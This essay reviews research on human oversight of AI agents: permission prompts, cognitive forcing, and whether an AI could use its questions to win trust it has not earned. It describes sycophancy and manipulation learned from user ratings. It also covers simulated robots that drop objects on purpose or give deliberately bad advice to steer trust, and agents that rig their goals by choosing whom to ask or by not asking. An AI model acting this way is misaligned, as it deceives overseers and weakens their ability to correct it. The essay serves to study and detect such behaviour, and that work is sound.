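Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they were right in about 67% of those cases with forcing and 72% without.

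The same figures give estimates of sensitivity (d′) and the threshold for objecting (c), if we treat wrong advice as the signal and choosing a different ingredient as an objection. With forcing, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. People seem to have become somewhat better at telling bad advice from good and readier to disagree with both. These estimates are approximate, partly because people sometimes picked a different ingredient by mistake.

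The forcing designs added less effort and reduced liking less than the abstract suggests. People found them more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) but no more mentally demanding. They trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their evidence is largely a correlation between higher trust and liking and worse performance when the AI's advice was wrong. That could simply mean that people who trust an AI more are more likely to follow its wrong advice.

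The researchers also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking, and on one measure it did. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who found the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%, while among the others it rose only from 3% to about 6%. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient to remove.

Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric judgements of violence risk. It also cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

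One plausible reading is that making people think helps only if thinking can reveal the mistake. A person who pauses over a photograph of a meal can look for the starchy food, but a programmer who pauses over a command that runs a hidden script has nothing more to look at. If each of 60 prompts made her wait 30 seconds, she would also lose half an hour.

### Asking about the agent's assumptions

Plans give people more to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. After a short warm-up, each person reviewed four six-step plans, three of which contained a planted fault. The plan for analysing app reviews had an incorrect step, the one for tidying up council meeting minutes lacked a necessary step, and the one for summarising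 a news article had irrelevant steps.

Everyone first judged how ready the plan and draft were. One group then pressed "Proceed". Another group chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed about the project to include it, by picking from a list or writing an answer. A third group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group answered both kinds of question. Everyone then gave a final judgement and wrote feedback for the AI.

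The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental workload. But people thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the one that reduces overreliance less. Asking both questions may have been ineffective or even harmful.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it is better to have people analyse an argument than test a hypothesis. A simpler explanation may be that people have to compare the plan with the task to work out what the AI assumed, but can work out what would happen if a step failed without questioning whether the step belongs there. It would be useful to know whether asking about assumptions also helps with a missing step, since that step isn't in the plan to ask about.

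This is the closest experiment to plan approval in a coding agent, but the participants already had the finished draft, while a programmer has to judge the plan before seeing any results. They could also earn a bonus for good feedback, and most of the plans were faulty. On the other hand, even the control group had to commit to a judgement and then reconsider it, so the assumptions question improved on a review that was already more careful than pressing "approve".

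In the smart-lock experiment, clarifying questions about people's preferences, asked before the AI answered, made them check less. The short question about assumptions could make people check better, perhaps because it came after the answer and was about what the AI had taken for granted.

Another approach is to let people edit the AI's assumptions. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which breaking a data analysis into editable subgoals and assumptions made the results easier to verify and steer. A coding agent's plan could similarly list "discounts apply before tax" on its own line, where the programmer can change it.

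### Rewriting a permission prompt

Suppose the thirty-first prompt in the programmer's session looks like this:

> Run "python3 migrate.py --target prod"? Yes / No

It tells her almost nothing unless she knows what the script does and notices that "prod" means the live system. A better version might be:

> This will change the live shop database, which customers are using now. It will add a discount column to the orders table and delete the column "promo_old", which contains data for 2,140 orders.
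>
> The deletion can't be reversed without a backup. The latest backup is from 2 a.m., so restoring it would lose today's orders.
>
> You haven't said which database to use. The agent assumed the live one because the settings file lists it first.
>
> Which database should it change? Test copy / Live / Neither

Several of these changes have some indirect support, but nobody has tested a prompt like this one as a whole.

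| Change | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Says in plain words what will happen, and where | Indirect: a cluttered page made pilots miss an error |
| Mentions the deletion she didn't ask for | Indirect: pilots often missed automation doing more than they expected, but nobody tested this remedy |
| Says whether she can undo it | None for catching errors |
| States the agent's assumption | Partial: working out an AI's assumptions reduced overreliance, but here the prompt supplies the assumption |
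| Offers a choice of database | None for catching errors |

The new version describes the doubt in words because a bare percentage may not help. In the experiment with meals, people who saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was uncertain did no better than people who saw only the explanation. In a small pilot study reported in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had the robot Simon shrug when it was unsure and point to the piece to replace. The early results suggested that this could make teaching faster and more accurate, but the pilot can't separate the effects of the shrug and the pointing.

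For a few actions that are very hard to undo, such as deleting customers' orders, an agent could follow the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues more closely. Before showing its own explanation, it could ask the programmer why she thinks it chose the live database and offer three or four possible reasons to pick from. It would be absurd to do this for every test run.

The rewritten prompt can describe only what the agent has noticed. If the agent has missed that the script deletes a column, the programmer will get a clear, reassuring description that is wrong. Wherever possible, the list of changes should therefore come from a trial run on a copy of the database, with separate software recording what the script altered.

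A company could test the two wordings by randomly choosing which one to show for the same planted command. It should also use them for safe commands, to count false alarms. The sessions would need to be long, because the new version takes perhaps 20 seconds to read and people may have stopped reading it by the fiftieth time.

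## Could a system use its questions to win trust it has not earned?

Employees sometimes ask for feedback to make their boss think well of them. In 1991, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Robert Bies argued that people manage impressions this way, for example by asking how they are doing just after a success. *Reflections on the looking glass* (2003), a review of research on feedback at work, discusses how people's wish to protect or improve their image affects how often, when and whom they ask, and what they ask about. An AI system could also engage in strategic asking, which means choosing whether, when, whom or how to ask in order to influence the overseer's trust or scrutiny rather than to get information.

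People often expect asking for feedback to hurt their image. In *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, Ashford and Northcraft (1992) had 67 students play a manager who answered ten office memos and could request feedback after each one. Students asked less when two observers sat nearby, especially if they believed the observers were judging what kind of person they were. Students asked more when told that others asked after almost every memo, but they still asked less when observed.

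The fear was mostly misplaced. In a second experiment, 312 managers at a college read about a colleague called Bob, who had given a presentation the day before. Some read that Bob asked them for feedback on it, and others read that he asked only for a copy of an article.

| Average rating of Bob | Asked for the article | Asked for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Superior performer: personal qualities | 5.24 | 5.71 |
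| Superior performer: ability and prospects | 3.80 | 4.18 |
| Average performer: personal qualities | 4.28 | 4.16 |
| Average performer: ability and prospects | 2.96 | 2.93 |

Asking made good performers look better but did nothing for average ones. If the same is true of machines, a system couldn't use questions to make up for a poor record. But questions would add most to people's trust in systems that have usually been right, which people already tend to check too little.

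Supervisors' beliefs about why subordinates ask for feedback also seem to matter. In *Feedback-seeking behavior and leader-member exchange*, Lam, Huang and Snape studied 499 pairs of supervisors and subordinates in China. Subordinates who asked for more feedback had better relationships with their supervisors, and performed better on objective measures, only when the supervisors thought they were mainly trying to do the job better. Supervisors have reason to question the motive, since *When can feedback-seeking behavior result in a better performance rating?* (2016) found that employees who wanted to improve their image were more likely to ask. A user may be less suspicious of a coding agent, because it may not occur to her that its questions could have any purpose other than getting the answer.

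People who ask for feedback don't always get higher ratings, though. Temple University's *Seek and Ye Shall Find* describes about 11,000 feedback exchanges in four organisations, in which employees who asked for feedback tended to receive lower scores but more detailed and positively framed comments. Perhaps struggling employees ask more, or colleagues are more honest with someone who has invited criticism.

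### By design, by training or by planning

An AI system could ask the same questions as an employee who is deliberately trying to impress, but without any such intention, because a designer or a training process selected those questions.

A designer might test several clarifying questions and keep the one users like best. That may improve the product, but the experiment on AI-generated plans showed that the question people prefer isn't always the one that most reduces overreliance.

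Designers can also influence trust through the order of events. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a simulated classifier's verdicts on 14 images. The classifier made either no mistakes or one, which came at the start, at the end or at a random point. Trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could, deliberately or by accident, make a session "end on a high note". They didn't study questions, but a designer has at least as much control over when a system asks a question as over the order of its verdicts.

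Training can produce the same result without anyone choosing the questions. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' responses. If people give higher ratings after a pleasant question, training will make such questions more common, even if the model has no information about why.

There is good evidence that rewarding approval can cause sycophancy, in which a model says what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or useful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their own views. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on the approval of simulated users learned to manipulate them.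 Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it made the model far too flattering. The company later wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In the same year, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that participants trusted a sycophantic model more.

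All of this concerns answers and advice, but the smart-lock experiment suggests that the same pressure could apply to questions. Participants who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied with it, even though they accepted more faulty answers. A developer who trained on that satisfaction would be rewarding the assistant for asking questions, as well as for any real improvement the questions brought.

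Finally, a model could plan, asking a question because it predicts how the question will affect the overseer. To do this, it would need some representation of how she responds and a goal that her trust or inattention would serve. Planning is the most worrying possibility because the model could adapt. A designer can choose questions by a better measure, and a developer can stop rewarding a bad habit, but a model with the goal of reducing scrutiny might respond to either change by looking for another way to do so.

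### What a question is evidence of

Whichever way a question came about, the overseer has to decide how much it should change her opinion. Suppose our programmer has a new coding agent and thinks it equally likely to be careful or careless. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise the odds when it asks her something:

odds after the question = odds before × P(question | careful) / P(question | careless)

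Here are three questions with invented probabilities. The fraction at the end of each is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a careful agent and a careless one would ask that question.

| Question | Careful agent asks | Careless agent asks | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is careful, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the box say "Promo code" or "Voucher"? | 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% |
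| The refund code returns the full price. Should it now return the discounted price? | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
| Does the discount apply before tax? (Her instructions already say so.) | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |

The question about the label is reasonable, and her answer will make the page more to her taste. But careful and careless agents are equally likely to ask it, so it gives her no reason to think this one has handled refunds properly. If she trusts the agent more with refunds because it asked, the agent hasn't earned that extra trust.

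The refund question is different because a careless agent would rarely notice the problem. By the same reasoning, if the problem is there and the agent doesn't raise it, the chance that it is careful falls to 39%. Weighted by how likely the agent is to ask or stay silent, the two possible results average exactly 50%, the programmer's estimate before the session. So if that estimate is right and she revises it correctly, she can't expect her trust to rise on average. People who trust an agent more for asking but never trust it less for failing to ask are making a mistake.

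In the smart-lock experiment, the ratio was close to 1 because the assistant asked its questions before both correct and faulty answers. The questions were therefore no evidence that an answer met the fixed requirements, and any extra confidence that it did was unearned.

Even the refund question may not stay informative. If it reliably impresses programmers, developers will have a reason to train agents to ask it, even if the agents become no more careful. Once careless agents ask it 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2. At 40% the ratio is 1, and the question is no better evidence than the one about the label. It is probably better to look for questions that are hard to ask without having done the work. An agent can learn to ask "What about refunds?" in every project that involves a shop, but it would have more trouble pointing out that the refund code rounds down while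 the tax code rounds up unless it had read both.

Questions and other exchanges can raise trust for good reasons, so higher trust is not by itself evidence of manipulation. In the experiments of *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), when robots and people calibrated their beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities, they worked better together and the people trusted the robots more. The overseer's trust is unearned if it rises as much for a careless system as for a careful one, or if it spreads to parts of the work unrelated to the question.

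A system's question is strategic if the system would not have asked it without the effect on its overseer's trust, but that is separate from whether her trust is deserved. An agent might raise the refund problem only to look thorough, and she would still get correct refunds and be right to trust it. The motive would become a problem when the agent could look thorough without fixing anything.

### Robots that plan around trust

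Researchers have already built machines that estimate how much people trust them, mostly with good intentions. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for something, the person working with it could take over or let it continue. The robot couldn't observe trust directly, so it estimated the person's trust from what they did and predicted how each success or failure would change it.

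The model of the person is simple:

P(person lets it continue) = S(b × r₁ + (1 − b) × r₂)

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust. The rewards for success and failure are r₁ and r₂, and S turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. A bottle earns 1 point if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. The glass earns 3 points if the robot succeeds and loses 9 if it breaks. If b is 0.5 for both, the person lets the robot take a bottle 62% of the time and the glass 5% of the time. If b for the glass is 0.9, she lets the robot take it 86% of the time.

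The robot therefore starts with the bottles to build trust and leaves the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass. Among 201 people who watched videos online, those with the trust-building robot intervened 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. With a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 71% for the glass and 100% for the can.

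The robot never dropped anything in these experiments, so people were right to step in less. The researchers then simulated a robot that would break the glass nine times out of ten and could also fail on purpose. If the person seemed too trusting, this robot dropped the bottles so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. It planned to lower her trust because its reward was the team's score.

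For comparison, they simulated a robot that maximised only the person's trust. It reached for the glass first. Trust was lowest at the beginning, so the person would probably take over before seeing the robot fail, and a failure then would reduce trust less than a later one. But when the robot that maximised the team's score had the same weakness and couldn't fail on purpose, it also started with the glass, so that the person would take over and save the glass. The two robots made the same first move for different reasons, so someone who sees a system hand over a hard task can't tell from that alone whether it is being sensible about its limits or hiding them.

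*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts 15 sites and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. The robot uses one of two models of how a person who distrusts it will behave. In the first, she ignores its advice and uses her own judgement. In the second, she does the opposite of what it says.

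The robot that expects people to ignore it gives honest advice. The robot that expects defiance can do well with either high or low trust, because a person who reliably does the opposite of what it recommends is as easy to steer as one who obeys. When the person's trust is middling or low, this robot deliberately gives bad advice, and she does the right thing because she distrusts it. Nobody programmed it to manipulate her. Its goals were to keep her safe and save time, and its assumption that she would defy it made lying the best way to achieve them.

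Guo and colleagues corrected most of this by adding what they call a trust-seeking reward, which the robot gets when its advice turns out to be right and which is largest at the early sites. In the simulations that started with low trust and had an accurate robot, average trust at the end rose from 0.22 to 0.35 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but the mission score worsened from −768 to −833. The name is a little misleading, since the robot is rewarded for being correct. A reward for trust itself could have very different effects if the robot had some other way to gain trust.

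In both models, trust depends only on how the robot performs. The robots ask no questions, and asking one could not have raised trust in these models. A planner whose model of trust included the findings on clarifying questions could also use questions to raise trust, and how it used them would depend on its reward. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows that a robot can exploit people's assumption that its actions are straightforwardly rational, but in the paper's user study this made the robot more communicative and people more involved.

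### Choosing whom to ask

A system that learns its goals from people has another reason to choose its questions carefully, because the answers decide what counts as success. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The child will score 10 as a banker or 1 as a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal, and so the score, by choosing which parent to ask.

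Suppose that asking the mother takes an extra point off the child's score. The child still asks her, since 9 is better than 1. But asking the father and then going into banking anyway would have been better by a banker's standards, and asking the mother is worse by a doctor's standards too. Since losing the point leaves the child worse off under either goal, the only reason to give it up is to influence which goal the child adopts.

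Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid containing a father, a mother who was further away, money and a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with one that couldn't gain by influencing its goal.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner did | Its true score | The other learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, though it could already predict her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
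| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, and they might disagree | Asked the father, because he was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The agent in the middle row is the most relevant to oversight. As long as it didn't ask, its goal remained an even mixture of banking and medicine, and taking the money scored 4.9 against that goal. If it had asked, the answer would have settled its goal as medicine, and its score would have been lower. It therefore did better by not asking, even though it could predict the answer.

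A coding agent could be in the same position. If its reward depends on finishing tasks, and the programmer would probably refuse a change that makes the task easier, asking her can only slow it down. It might also do better by asking her colleague, who approves everything. Armstrong and colleagues mention another algorithm that earns a reward when a user correctly enters a secret password, so it has an incentive to give the user the password while nominally asking for it. A leading question in a permission prompt is a milder version, since it also supplies the answer it is supposed to request.

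Their remedy is to base the goal on what people would have said if the agent had behaved in a fixed, default way. They compare this to telling a machine to follow the instructions that would have been in an envelope if nobody had switched it on. The machine can still put its own note in the envelope, but gains nothing by doing so.

This works on the grid, but it would be hard to apply to a real assistant because someone has to specify the default and work out what people would have said. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to rig it. A programmer needs to be able to change her mind while the assistant is working, so she will probably have to accept some risk of rigging. The agents on the grid could also predict exactly what each parent would say. A language model can rarely do this, although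 it can make a good guess when its user has refused the same thing three times.

### When deferring serves the system

A system can also have good reasons to ask. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it should go ahead. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot as trying to maximise the person's utility while being unsure what that utility is.

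Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Acts without asking | 2 |
| Asks a person who always judges correctly | 6 |
| Asks a person who allows every good action and stops 5% of bad ones | 2.2 |
| Asks a person who refuses 5% of actions at random | 1.9 |

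A robot that is uncertain what its overseer wants and expects her to judge well should ask her, even if no rule requires it, because she will stop it in exactly the cases where it would do harm. But this reason disappears if the robot is certain about what she wants, and it is very weak if she hardly ever stops anything. If she refuses at random (a d′ of zero), even a robot whose only goal is her benefit does better by not asking. An overseer who stops paying attention therefore lets errors through and also weakens a well-meaning system's reason to consult her.

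Differences in what the person and the AI know cause another difficulty. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI that shares the person's goals sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when she is perfectly rational. For example, a coding agent that has seen test results the programmer hasn't might expect her to refuse a change she would approve if she knew about them. More communication between the two never makes the outcome worse if both play optimally, but a limited amount can lead the AI to defer less.

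*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to tasks with many steps. At each step, an agent chooses whether to "play" or "ask", while the overseer chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The overseer can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and she is overseeing. If the agent plays, her choice has no effect, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

Overman and Bayati prove that under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting alone instead of asking can't make the overseer worse off by doing so. One condition is that the two players' incentives fit together in a particular way, which is guaranteed if they receive the same reward. The reward in their experiments deducts points for an unsafe action, for each request and for each act of oversight:

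reward = −(penalty if the action is unsafe) − (cost of asking, if the agent asks) − (cost of overseeing, if the person oversees)

Overman and Bayati trained two language models with about 30 billion parameters each, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on situations such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. In 30 test scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps. Anthropic's testers gave much less attention to dangerous commands, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that no human took part in their experiment. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to ask selectively when its overseer reliably oversees the risky steps.

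The proof can tolerate some difference between the agent's reward and the overseer's, but not much. If each player's private reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step, and γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before, then an agent that gains by not asking can cost the overseer at most

4κ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, the maximum loss is 400 times κ, the size of the system's private reward. The paper's grid experiment set a penalty of 0.1 for each request and 50 for an unsafe action. A private reward of 0.1 would therefore allow a loss of up to 40, or 80% of the penalty for an unsafe action. The real loss could be far smaller. But a reward for pleasing the user is a private reward of this kind, and nobody knows how to keep it below a fraction of a point.

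Approval could also change the agent's incentive to ask. In the Oversight Game, every request carries a penalty, so the agent asks only where asking prevents enough harm. If users enjoyed being consulted and the developer trained on their ratings, training would in effect reward the agent for each question. This would encourage pleasant questions at safe steps without adding any incentive to ask unwelcome ones at risky steps.

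### Catching a system at it

The formal work shows that a capable system could ask strategically, and the work on sycophancy shows that training can reward something similar. Neither shows how often deployed models do this. Ordinary logs are of little help because they don't record the questions a model avoided asking. For instance, Anthropic's breakdown of why Claude Code stops covers only the times it did stop.

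A more direct test is whether a model asks less when it expects a refusal. A researcher could write pairs of tasks that differ only in what the overseer has said about her preferences. In one version, she has been relaxed about changes to the orders table, and in the other she has repeatedly turned them down. Neither version specifies whether the new change is allowed. The researcher would count how often the model asks, leaves the table alone, or makes the change without asking.

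It would be a bad sign if the model made more changes to the table without asking when the overseer is likely to object. Fewer questions would not be suspicious if the model left the table alone, since that is what she seems to want. If a model made changes without asking in 10% of the relaxed cases and 20% of the strict ones, about 200 tasks of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.

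Even then, the model might have avoided the question because it had information the overseer lacked, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The researcher could rerun the strict cases after giving the overseer the relevant facts, and tell the model that she has them. A model whose only goal was to help her would then have much less reason to avoid the question.

The example of the two parents suggests a test in which the model chooses between two reviewers who reply equally fast. One knows the code well and often objects, while the other knows little about it and approves almost everything. A model that asks questions to get information should prefer the expert, at least on risky steps, while one that asks to get permission should prefer the less knowledgeable reviewer.

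Detecting questions that please users but don't help with the task requires another method. A researcher can return to the point where the model asked, supply each possible answer in turn, and let the model finish. If the model does the same thing whatever the answer, the question served no purpose in the task. Models will ask some useless questions through poor judgement. To find out whether training is responsible, a developer could compare the same model before and after training on user ratings. If useless questions became more common and the people who received them gave higher ratings, the training would be the likely cause.

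The models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained treated most users properly and manipulated a small minority, so an average over all overseers could look fine even if a model manipulated a few of them. It would make sense to include a few simulated overseers who are unusually easy to please and report their results separately. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and ask more conscientiously than usual, much as the students changed their behaviour when someone was watching.

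These tests can show that a model's questions depend on the overseer's likely reaction, but not whether the model planned them. One clue would be how the model responds when its instructions mention that the overseer stops reading closely after she has answered a few questions. A model acting from fixed habit should carry on as before, while one that plans and has a reason to avoid scrutiny might change what it asks and when. A change wouldn't prove planning, because training can also produce habits that vary with the user. The model's written reasoning might reveal a plan, but the absence of one there would be weak evidence against planning, because models don't always write down what drives their behaviour.

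When a designer chooses the questions, the company's own experiments provide the evidence. Suppose the company tests two versions of a clarifying question and measures both user satisfaction and the share of planted errors users catch. If users prefer one version but catch fewer errors with it, the company's choice of which to release will show whether it values satisfaction or error detection more.
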